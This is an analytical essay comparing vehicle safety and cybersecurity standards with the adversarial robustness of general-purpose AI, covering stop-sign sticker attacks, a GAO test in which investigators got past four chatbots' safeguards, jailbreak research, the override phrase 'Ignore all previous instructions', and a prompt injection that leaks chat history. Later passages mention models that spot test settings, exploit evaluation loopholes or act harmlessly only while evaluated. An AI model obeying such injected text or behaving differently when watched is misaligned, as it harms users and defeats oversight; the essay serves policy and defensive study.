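# Lessons from vehicle regulation for the adversarial robustness of general-purpose AI

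## Deceptive inputs to cars and to general-purpose AI

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a learned system give a wrong or forbidden output. A learned system is software whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. Adversarial inputs can deceive cars that use neural networks for vision and can lead chatbots to do what their developers forbid. Governments have regulated cars for far longer than chatbots, and people on several sides of the AI policy debate have looked to car regulation for guidance.

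In the best-known vehicle example, researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign in a pattern they had computed beforehand, and an image-recognition network then consistently classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver would see a stop sign with some stickers on it. The network was a research classifier and the experiment caused no crash, but a car that acted on the network's output would drive straight through the junction. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a study of automated vehicles by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, describes the experiment.

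In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without telling the companies that run them. They gave two of the chatbots a scenario about an explosive device and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the tests triggered protections on all four, such as refusals, deletions and account suspensions. The investigators got around these protections and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable and has kept the prompts secret.

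The GAO test was small, and the companies disputed parts of it. GAO agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the four chatbots. Some of the output was wrong. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. OpenAI later gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals, which GAO did not verify. The test does not establish how much the chatbots would help a real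 attacker, but it does show that determined users could get past the protections on four widely used products. In an interview covered in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO similarly concluded that the companies do not fully control what they operate.

### Terms

A perception attack is an adversarial input that reaches a vehicle's sensors through the physical world. Examples include stickers on a sign, an image projected onto the road, a false satellite signal, and a false return to the lidar, the laser scanner that many automated vehicles use to measure distance.

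A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do what its developer's safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user or operator.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and that companies often adapt to particular uses. Frontier AI is the most capable subset. A car's sign-reading network has only one task, so it falls outside the definition.

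A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, or checking accounts. Developers combine these measures so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), training against malicious attacks improved during 2025 and prompt injection succeeded less often over time. These gains began from a weak starting point, and in December 2025 GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) still stated that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

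### Error about the world, and ability drawn out

The two opening examples are both adversarial inputs, but they cause different kinds of failure. The stickers make the network misidentify a stop sign. A jailbreak can work without causing any error, because it gets the model to give an answer that it was already able to give but that the developer had trained it to withhold. An accurate answer is then the worst outcome, and the mistakes that GAO's investigators found in the maps made the plans less dangerous.

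*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) stated this distinction early, saying that jailbreaks "aim to elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors". In its formal definition, an attacker takes a prompt *P* that asks for something the model should refuse, submits a modified prompt *P′*, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to *P*. The definition does not require the response to be true, and the researchers did not score answers for accuracy. One of their test requests was for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A successful jailbreak would get a language model to list the correct tools, whereas stickers on the sign would cause a vision network to mislabel it.

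Wei and his co-authors ran their experiments on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now old models, but their explanation of jailbreaks still bears on regulation. They traced jailbreaks to two features of training. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Developers also train a model on far more varied text than their safety training covers, so the model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts in the evaluation, including all 32 prompts adapted from the developers' own safety testing. Wei and his co-authors concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. A more capable model has more abilities for an attacker to exploit, and its safety mechanisms have to become as sophisticated as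 the model itself.

The relation between capability and safety is simpler for a car than for a chatbot. A vision system that recognises signs better, and in more conditions, is generally harder to fool, although a determined attacker may still find a pattern that works. In a chatbot, greater capability can reduce robustness.

Prompt injection shares features with both cases. The model makes a kind of mistake, because it treats a stranger's text as an instruction from its user, and the user is the victim, like the occupant of a deceived car. But the result may again be a competent action, such as sending out a file, that the model would rightly have performed if its user had asked for it.

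### How a car gets permission to be on the road

In Europe and Japan, a car maker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. Type approval is a public authority's permission for all vehicles of one design. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles or parts, a technical service tests them against the regulations, and the authority issues a certificate if they pass. The maker must then keep production in line with the approved design, which the authority can check. An approval from one EU member state is valid in the others. Many of the technical rules come from United Nations regulations that European countries and Japan both apply, including UN Regulation 155 on cyber security.

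The United States relies on self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues safety standards, and each maker certifies that its vehicles meet them, without needing official approval before sale. Once vehicles are on the market, the agency can test them, investigate defects and order recalls. The states regulate licensing, insurance and the rules of the road, and their rules for automated vehicles differ. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts strict testing requirements in California with more permissive frameworks in Arizona and Texas.

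How much a deceived sensor matters depends on whether a driver is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the car drives itself without human help within its operational design domain, the stated road, speed, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed the function. Level 5 removes those limits. An attentive driver at level 2 may notice a stop sign that the software missed, though experts at a meeting of the International Transport Forum warned that drivers at this level often react too late. At level 4 there is no driver to notice the sign. Relying on a human check also makes little sense for a jailbreak, because the person reading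 the output is the one who asked for it.

### What others have concluded from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made the comparison in 2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Her starting point was that driving software and language models work on the same principle, statistical guessing from past data. She drew five lessons:

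- Automation moves human error from the driver's seat to the writing of the software.
- The ways in which AI fails are hard to predict. Cars from many makers had begun to brake hard for no visible reason, and by May 2022 NHTSA had 758 such complaints about two Tesla models.
- A probability estimate is no substitute for judgement when information is missing.
- Models need maintenance as the world changes.
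- One failure can spread through a larger system, as when a knot of 20 Cruise robotaxis lost their connection and blocked traffic.

Cummings concluded that companies should not police themselves. She argued that agencies should define reasonable operating boundaries for systems that use AI and issue permits accordingly. Part of her contrast between language models and self-driving cars is out of date. She wrote that a language model may give its user nonsense while a self-driving car can kill, but three years later GAO was worried because so much of the chatbots' advice was sound. The failures she describes are all accidents, so her case for permits rests on unpredictability, and she says little about how a system should withstand someone who is trying to make it fail.

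The International Transport Forum briefly considered attackers. Its study, which grew out of an expert meeting in January 2023, argues that separate rules for vehicles and drivers no longer work once software does the driving. An approval may also become outdated, because the software can change after the authority has examined it. The Forum therefore wants oversight throughout the system's life, compulsory incident reporting, and test scenarios that authorities keep updating and select at random, so that makers cannot tune a car to a known test. In discussing altered signs, it says that authorities need to verify that a system is robust when someone deliberately tries to confuse it. But its main recommendations mention adversarial attacks only as a possible source of contaminated training data. The Forum extends some of its findings to trains and ships, but does not offer them as a model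 for AI in general. It suggests that transport authorities could learn from other sectors about AI testing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law draw the opposite lesson from this history. Their R Street Institute article, *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, first appeared in the Washington Examiner in April 2026. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a national framework for automated vehicles. Both failed after safety groups warned that the public would become crash-test dummies. More than 278,000 people died in US traffic between 2018 and 2024. Thierer and Frazier concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but they argue that earlier deployment would have saved many lives and that speculative fear prevented it. They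 see the same mistake in the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the country, and they want Congress to bar the states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

Their argument is strongest on the harm that delay causes, which regulators easily forget. It is weaker on what anyone could have known in 2017. The International Transport Forum, citing figures from 2023, put the driving experience of each robotaxi company at one to three million miles, while human drivers in the United States travelled about 74 million miles for each death. That was too little driving to show how often the automated cars would kill someone. Fleets have driven much further since, so the claim that they are safer than human drivers is better supported today than it was when Congress let the bills lapse.

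### When a lesson carries over

Cummings and the two R Street authors studied the same industry and gave opposite advice, so the comparison with cars cannot settle anything until it is clear why a given lesson held for them. A lesson carries over only if the features that made it true of cars are also present in general-purpose AI. Both use neural networks, but that is not enough, because a lesson may depend on something else, such as who the attacker is, what counts as a failure, or what the product replaces.

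The Forum's advice to vary the test scenarios applies to general-purpose AI as well as to cars. A carmaker that knows the test can design for it, and the car may then perform worse in other conditions. The same problem exists in general-purpose AI, possibly in a stronger form. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

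Thierer and Frazier's lesson applies only partly to general-purpose AI. If it held for cars, that was because automated vehicles would take over a task in which people already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and because crash records allow some comparison between human and automated drivers. Delaying general-purpose AI would also postpone benefits, in medicine, research and other fields. But general-purpose AI does not replace one activity with a known death toll, and those benefits don't come from the answers that safeguards are meant to block. A rule that made jailbreaks harder could still do harm if it delayed a useful model or caused it to refuse legitimate requests. Estimating that harm would require evidence about AI, because traffic statistics don't measure it.

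## How vehicle standards separate safety from security

Carmakers can use three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to prevent harm from a vehicle's electronics, each dealing with a different cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, and ISO/SAE 21434, developed with SAE International, covers attacks. Perception attacks fit this division badly because the attacker deliberately exploits the limits of the car's vision when nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

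### Malfunction, insufficiency and attack

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Werling, Faller and colleagues worked on BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), they explain that the standard assumes the specification is safe and covers only departures from it. In their pothole example, if the specification requires the car to slow down on bad surfaces, failing to do so is a malfunction that engineers have to guard against. If the specification doesn't mention bad surfaces, there is no malfunction to analyse and ISO 26262 produces no safety requirement.

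For each malfunction, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Risks too low for any level get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures under the standard.

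A camera can also misread a sign when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or shortfalls in performance. Engineers call this subject SOTIF, after the title. The standard applies where safety depends on the car's awareness of its surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms. Its scope includes misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee, but excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and "cybersecurity threats".

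The choice of process can change the result even when there is no attacker. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyses a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the example, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but it wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the feature. Under ISO 26262, this hazard gets only the QM label because the driver is still responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for a further assessment of the remaining risk. The engineers assume that this assessment finds the risk too high, and they add a requirement to confirm the car's location with several kinds of sensor.

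ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". A threat scenario is something that could harm a road user by damaging a security property, such as the integrity of data. Engineers express the risk in terms of its impact and how easily an attacker could succeed. The standard sets requirements for managing this risk from the vehicle's first concept to its scrapping, but prescribes no particular technology or solution.

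The vocabulary of ISO/SAE 21434 is broad enough to include perception attacks. It defines a "weakness" as any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, which seems to include a neural network's tendency to misread certain patterns. But the standard has no instructions about stickers or projected images. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) pointed to this problem when ISO 21448 was still a preliminary specification. The paper noted that ISO 21448 left security out of scope and that ISO/SAE 21434 did not address specific threats such as sensor attacks, so neither document dealt with the safety of a car whose sensors are under attack.

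### One stop sign, three causes

Suppose a car's camera misreads a stop sign, and the car drives into the junction and hits another vehicle. The misreading could have any of three causes.

- **A broken lens.** The crack distorts the image. This is a hardware fault, so it falls under ISO 26262. Engineers can estimate how often lenses fail, add an automatic check of image quality, and give the car a second source of information about signs.
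- **Dirt.** Mud covers part of the sign. The camera and software work as built, but they cannot recognise the sign in this state, so the problem falls under ISO 21448. Engineers can train and test the network on dirty signs, or have the car compare what it sees with a map.
- **A sticker.** A vandal has covered the same part of the sign with a sticker. If this is a cybersecurity threat, ISO 21448 excludes it and the responsibility passes to the people who apply ISO/SAE 21434. If it is not, the sticker is one more condition that the camera handles badly, like the mud.

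It is unclear whether the sticker is a safety problem or a security problem. The vandal has not touched the car, sent it a message or broken into any of its systems, so a security team could reasonably treat the sign as part of the road environment. A SOTIF team could as reasonably point to the exclusion in its own standard. The vandal's purpose also matters, because ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attack by deliberate actions aimed at a threat scenario. By that definition, someone who puts a pattern computed to fool the network on a stop sign is attacking the car, but a fan who advertises a band there is not, even though both stickers could cause the same misreading. The engineers who design the camera cannot know who will put a sticker on a sign.

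The error, the crash and the victims are the same in all three cases, but the responsible process depends on the cause, and it is unclear which process covers the sticker. Werling and colleagues found that the existing safety standards overlap in places and can leave "responsibility gaps" where they meet. Their finding concerns the boundaries between safety standards, but the risk of gaps is greater at the boundary with security, because ISO 21448 excludes security threats. A careful carmaker can still solve the problem internally by assigning altered signs to one team, which the standards do not prevent.

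### What UN Regulation 155 lists

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, whereas UN Regulation 155 binds makers wherever a government applies it. The text now in force, *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025), defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, but does not specify what makes a threat a cyber threat. A sticker on a sign can stop a camera, which is an electronic component, from reading that sign, but it does nothing to the camera itself. The definition can therefore be read as either including or excluding the sticker.

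Annex 5 of the Regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, along with mitigations. It has no row for altered road signs or images made to deceive a camera, though four rows cover related threats.

| Row | Threat | Mitigation for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofing of messages by impersonation, including satellite navigation messages | The vehicle verifies the authenticity and integrity of messages |
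| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems that have remote access |
| 20.3 | Circumventing monitoring systems, for example by tampering with messages | Access control; comparing data from different sources "could" help against manipulated sensor data |
| 32.1 | Physical manipulation, including of the information that a sensor collects | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

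The UNECE mitigations suit computer intrusions better than deceived sensors. The annex lists a control beside row 16.1, which concerns remote keys and immobilisers. Rows 16.2 and 16.3 have no entry of their own, so presumably all three share that control. But a person who shines a laser into a camera does not need remote access to the car. Verifying authenticity works for messages that carry a digital signature, which road signs lack. Row 32.1 covers sensor manipulation, but its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. Comparing different sources of data would be the most useful defence against a perception attack, but UNECE mentions it only in a row about evading monitoring.

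The maker must also consider any relevant risk that is not on the list, and must find an appropriate mitigation where a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. A maker whose risk assessment includes altered signs therefore has to address them. The approval authority checks that assessment and needs staff who understand automotive risk assessment. A footnote gives all three standards as examples of what those staff should know. They might notice that altered signs are missing from an assessment, but the Regulation does not require them to check.

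A dispute over row 4.1 shows how influential the annex's examples can be. At a January 2023 meeting of the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, SAE objected to the row's treatment of false satellite signals. According to the session report reproduced with SAE's *UN R155* (2023), SAE's expert accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence but wanted the example removed until the technology was in wide use. The British expert replied that the Regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said that an example could become a requirement in practice, and that this had already happened to a company supplying parts to a carmaker's suppliers.

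According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a proposal of April 2023 sought to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing threats. All 35 parties present voted for it, and it took effect on 5 January 2024. The subject and timing suggest that SAE's objection contributed, although the record does not give it as the reason. The current wording still includes satellite navigation messages in row 4.1 and pairs them with an authenticity check, so SAE did not get all it wanted. If suppliers treat the listed examples as requirements, as SAE's expert claimed, they probably also pay less attention to threats that the list omits, such as altered signs.

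### Attempts to join the processes

Some engineers have tried to analyse safety and security together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, argue that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing if it leaves out the effects of security. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. They call their approach security-informed safety. The British standards body BSI had published a code of practice for it, PAS 11281, in 2018. Bloomfield and colleagues applied the code to a golf cart that used a camera, lidar and a neural network to avoid obstacles.

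In a conventional hazard analysis, engineers examine each flow of data in a system and work out what would happen if the data were missing or wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues added malicious acts to the possible causes. One entry covers the camera delivering no image and lists two causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Either could make the cart stop unnecessarily. The existing protections were a comparison with the lidar and checks before each test, and the engineers recommended automatic checks of the camera feed and of image quality. The hardware failure and the tampering share one entry and one set of remedies, and an altered sign could be listed in the same kind of table as a cause of wrong data.

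The trial was limited because the golf cart was a research vehicle that its builders had not developed to any automotive standard, and because the team carried out only one of the seven steps in its risk assessment method. The team expected industry to find the code of practice challenging.

Shimizu and colleagues, most of them at Mitsubishi Electric, focused on attacks against sensors. They added an attacker to the SOTIF process, which looks for situations where a working system performs too poorly. They analyzed a car whose automatic emergency braking relied on radar, cameras and lidar. They identified 15 hazard scenarios and matched them with 11 types of known sensor attack to get 102 attack scenarios. In one, a printed pattern prevents the camera from detecting a pedestrian.

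They then built a simulator and ran several tests in which someone jams the radar as a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles. When the car relied on radar alone, it detected the pedestrian too late and crashed. When it combined radar with the camera, it stopped in time. Another test examined a filter that reduces false detections by confirming an object only after the sensors have picked it up in a minimum number of readings. Requiring two out of two readings led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring nine out of twelve, but the car sometimes braked too early. An engineer who wants to avoid needless braking has reason to choose the stricter nine-out-of-twelve rule, and would see that it leads to more crashes under jamming only if the same analysis included an attacker. The reported results come from simulation and concern radar jamming, so they do not show how the car would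 cope with a printed pattern.

ISO has also issued a specification for safety-related vehicle systems that use AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements as sources of risk. The list does not mention attacks, although a sign misread because of a sticker could count as an output insufficiency. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the specification as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and they use it to derive requirements for software that checks whether the car is on a suitable road. Their robustness requirement is that the software lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is off by up to five metres, the camera image is noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. An attacker who sends a false satellite signal can shift the position much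 further than five metres. Their requirement to combine satellite, camera and radar data could help against such an attacker, but they wrote it to handle drift and sensor failure.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, centres on the safety case for the whole vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues described it in early 2020, when the draft was under ballot, as guidance for assessing safety cases repeatably throughout a system's life. A safety case is meant to show that the vehicle is safe, whatever the danger, so one argument can cover the lens, the mud and the sticker. That helps only if the maker includes deliberate deception in the argument and supports that part with test evidence.

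The framework that BMW used to get its level 3 system approved combines ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in a single process. It addresses hardware and software faults, performance limits and insufficient specifications, but not attacks. Combining the two safety standards therefore still leaves security separate.

### The case for separate processes

Keeping the safety and security processes separate has practical advantages. Safety engineers know how components wear out and how drivers react, while security engineers know how people break into systems. Few people are expert in both, so a single process might leave safety or security to staff who do not understand it. Bloomfield and colleagues partly accept this. Their joint analysis needed a larger team, with specialists from both fields, and they judged that the industry needed more training before it could do such work routinely.

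The evidence also differs, as an example from Werling and colleagues makes clear. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice respectively. From these results the engineers estimate failure probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently of one another, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

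*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000. Without knowledge of the separate sensors, the engineers would need roughly 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate.

This calculation works for accidents but not for attacks. An attacker can interfere with two sensors at once, so their failures are no longer independent, and can choose a situation that never came up in the 1,000 encounters. Security engineers therefore have to study what an attacker could do and how hard it would be. Combining the two kinds of evidence in one number could make a car look safer than it is, because a very low rate of accidental failure is weak evidence that the car can withstand deliberate interference.

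Another reason to separate safety from security is that attacks change faster than hardware faults. A newly published attack can make a defence useless overnight, but it has little effect on how often lenses crack. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore aims to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods". The difference is smaller for neural networks. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) points out that fine-tuning a network changes its behaviour and makes earlier validation obsolete. A carmaker that retrains its vision system therefore has to renew its safety evidence, even if attackers have done nothing new.

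Separation also has a drawback, which Werling and colleagues describe for the two safety standards. ISO 21448 states that insufficiencies need their own framework because they require different measures from faults, but manufacturers then have to keep two sets of documents consistent. This works well enough while a driver is watching the road, but from level 3 the same perception components have to meet high standards for both faults and performance. Werling and colleagues found that much of the development work was the same for both standards and that combining it made the process simpler and safer.

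The differences in skills, evidence and pace justify separate specialists and tests, but they do not require separate lists of hazards. A maker could record "camera misreads stop sign" once, list the lens, the mud and the sticker as causes, and assign a team to each, much as Bloomfield and colleagues did for the missing camera image. The standards could require this in future, because ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision and ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) is under review.

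## Whether a jailbreak is a safety hazard or a security threat

A jailbreak, like the sticker on the stop sign, could be classed as a safety hazard or a security threat. The people who study a model's harmful outputs are responsible for safety hazards, while those who defend systems against intruders are responsible for security threats. Researchers disagree about which it is, largely because some define the two terms by who suffers the harm, some by which part of the system fails, and some by whether anyone meant to cause the harm.

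Whether a jailbreak is classed as a safety hazard or a security threat can determine whether anyone works to prevent it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives two American examples. The National Science Foundation funded research on safe learning systems but excluded work on securing them against adversaries. Safety rules already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cyber security, and Congress legislated on the matter in 2022. A law that requires only "safe" AI could similarly fail to cover attacks. In Chinese and Russian a single word means both safety and security, so an international agreement on AI safety might also mean different things to the countries that sign it.

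### Direction of harm, broken safeguards and intent

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the natural environment, while security means protecting the system from outside harm, often by a hostile person. In practice, security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A dangerous answer does its harm outside the model, so by these definitions it is a safety problem. Khlaaf concludes that engineers should look for dangerous answers with hazard analysis, which starts from the harm a system could do, whereas threat modelling, the usual security method, starts from the system to be protected.

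Khlaaf applies this to red teaming. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers had borrowed the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model later. In her view, that work explores the harm a model could do but does little to measure how well the model resists attack. She would call it boundary or stress testing.

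The weak point of this argument is that in a jailbreak the user first acts on the system, by getting past a safeguard, and the system's answer then affects other people. Testing has also changed since 2023. GAO's investigators, for example, also tested whether the four companies could detect misuse and respond to it, which is close to what Khlaaf means by a security exercise.

Attackers also complicate the probability estimates used in hazard analysis. Khlaaf's risk index multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. In one of her examples, a language model produces biased text with "occasional" likelihood, meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If a chatbot answers ten million requests a day, a flaw that appears by accident once in a million times would cause about ten failures a day. But as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows how to trigger such a flaw may be able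 to do so every time.

The difference changes what developers try to minimise. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*) be the harm that a model with settings *θ* does when it receives input *x*. To reduce accidents, a developer chooses *θ* to make the average harm small:

min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from ordinary use.

To withstand attack, the developer has to make the worst case small:

min over *θ* of max *L*(*θ*, *x*), with *x* any input that the attacker can send.

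A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Qi and colleagues think this explains much of the argument over safety training, which reduces accidental harm even though determined attackers get around it.

Khlaaf partly answers this by treating a threat as one kind of hazard, which lets a safety assessment use threat models to account for attackers. She also accepts that nobody yet has a good way to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail. But the people who write an assessment decide whether it covers attackers in practice, and the vehicle standard for systems that work as built excludes cybersecurity threats.

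Qi and colleagues instead classify a jailbreak by what it defeats. Security protects particular properties of a system, including a working safeguard, and a jailbreak uses a manipulated input to defeat that safeguard. It is therefore a security failure even if the answer is of little use. This is their response to critics who say that jailbroken chatbots give naive and impractical advice about bombs. The critics may be right about the present harm, but the weakness will matter more as models improve. GAO's findings two years later are consistent with that prediction but do not confirm it, because they lack a controlled comparison.

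A model with no safeguards would never suffer a security failure under this test, because it has nothing to break, yet it would give dangerous help to anyone who asked. The test also counts all breaches equally, whether a prompt gets a model to list the tools for cutting down a stop sign or to explain a weapon. A developer who tracked only breaches could improve its record by forbidding less. Qi and colleagues avoid these problems by also asking for safety objectives. They describe a chain in which an attacker causes a security failure, and any harm to people that follows is a matter of safety.

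Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Safety concerns unintended harm, for example from software bugs or misaligned objectives, and security concerns deliberate attacks. They argue that each needs its own tools, and illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can protect the message against random noise by attaching a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates to detect errors. But Eve, who wants to alter the message, can calculate a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her. Since jailbreaks and prompt injections are deliberate, they classify both as security problems. They think the first *International AI Safety Report* blurs the distinction by counting malicious use as a safety risk.

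Their example is a weaker argument for separating safety from security than it first appears. The keyed code also detects random noise, so Bob can reject a damaged message without knowing whether anyone damaged it on purpose. Chatbots have nothing like the key, and a chemistry student and someone planning an attack may ask about nerve agents in identical words. Lin and colleagues' summary of chatbot risks lists harmful instructions under safety and the jailbreaks that elicit them under security. The same answer would therefore fall under one or the other depending on the motives of a user whom the developer usually can't identify. Motives can also be mixed. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour turned offensive in 2016, as a case of people sending hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

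### Attack and repair

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how developers repair their models than on whether a jailbreak counts as a safety hazard or a security threat. Most developers add safety late, through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of what a model should and shouldn't answer. Williams-King and colleagues argue that this repeats an old cycle in computer security, in which an attacker finds a way in, the defender blocks it, and similar ways in stay open. Attacks take little effort because a new jailbreak is only a new piece of text, and bloggers keep lists of ones that work. Defences take more effort and generalise poorly. The paper cites a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences generally ineffective.

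Williams-King and colleagues compare jailbreaks most closely to memory corruption. A computer keeps a program's instructions and its data in the same memory, and in languages such as C a programming mistake can let an attacker's data overwrite or pass for instructions. These errors make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, despite decades of work on defences. A language model similarly receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. According to the researchers, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's written instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Programmers can prevent memory corruption by choosing a language that rules it out, or by proving their code correct at great expense. Williams-King and colleagues expect attackers to keep defeating defences until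 AI developers find a comparable solution.

The parallel with memory safety fails where the rules are vague. Software can check the exact rule that a program must not write outside the memory it has reserved, but no exact rule separates a dangerous chemistry answer from a useful one. A firmer boundary between instructions and data could help against prompt injection, but it would do little about a user who asks for weapons help, because users are supposed to give instructions. Patching has also achieved more than the prediction suggests. The falling success rate of prompt injection shows that repeated repairs can make attacks harder even if they never end them.

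Williams-King and colleagues extend the comparison to models that escape their developers' control. Some malware checks for signs that it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly until it reaches a real target. A capable model could do the same during an evaluation. Security methods would then be useful even without an outside attacker.

### Four cases

The definitions agree on some cases and divide on others. The table applies them to four.

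| Case | Khlaaf: direction of harm | Qi and colleagues: broken property | Lin and colleagues: intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets weapons help | Safety | Security, then safety if harm follows | Security |
| A hidden instruction harms the user | Both | Security, then safety | Security |
| An innocent wording defeats a safeguard | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| AI agents break into another company with no human attacker | Safety for the developer, security for the victim | Both | Safety for the developer |

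The weapons case shows that the choice of label can shift responsibility as well as work. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law, which they describe as unsettled. A company that had no safeguards could be liable if its model led to harm. If another company had followed best practice and users got round its safeguards, a court might find that the users had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. A developer facing a lawsuit would therefore have reason to call the jailbreak an attack. Its engineers would still need to know whether the safeguard held and how useful the answer was.

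Prompt injection is the easiest case to classify as a security threat, because the sender is hostile and neither the operator nor the user wants the result. In one demonstration that Qi and colleagues cite, hidden text could make Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, produce a malicious link. Clicking the link would send the user's chat history to the attacker. But a security team can't fix this problem alone. It can restrict where links lead, but the people who train the model have to make it less likely to obey text in a document. Lin and colleagues likewise describe an overly trusting model as a safety weakness that attackers exploit.

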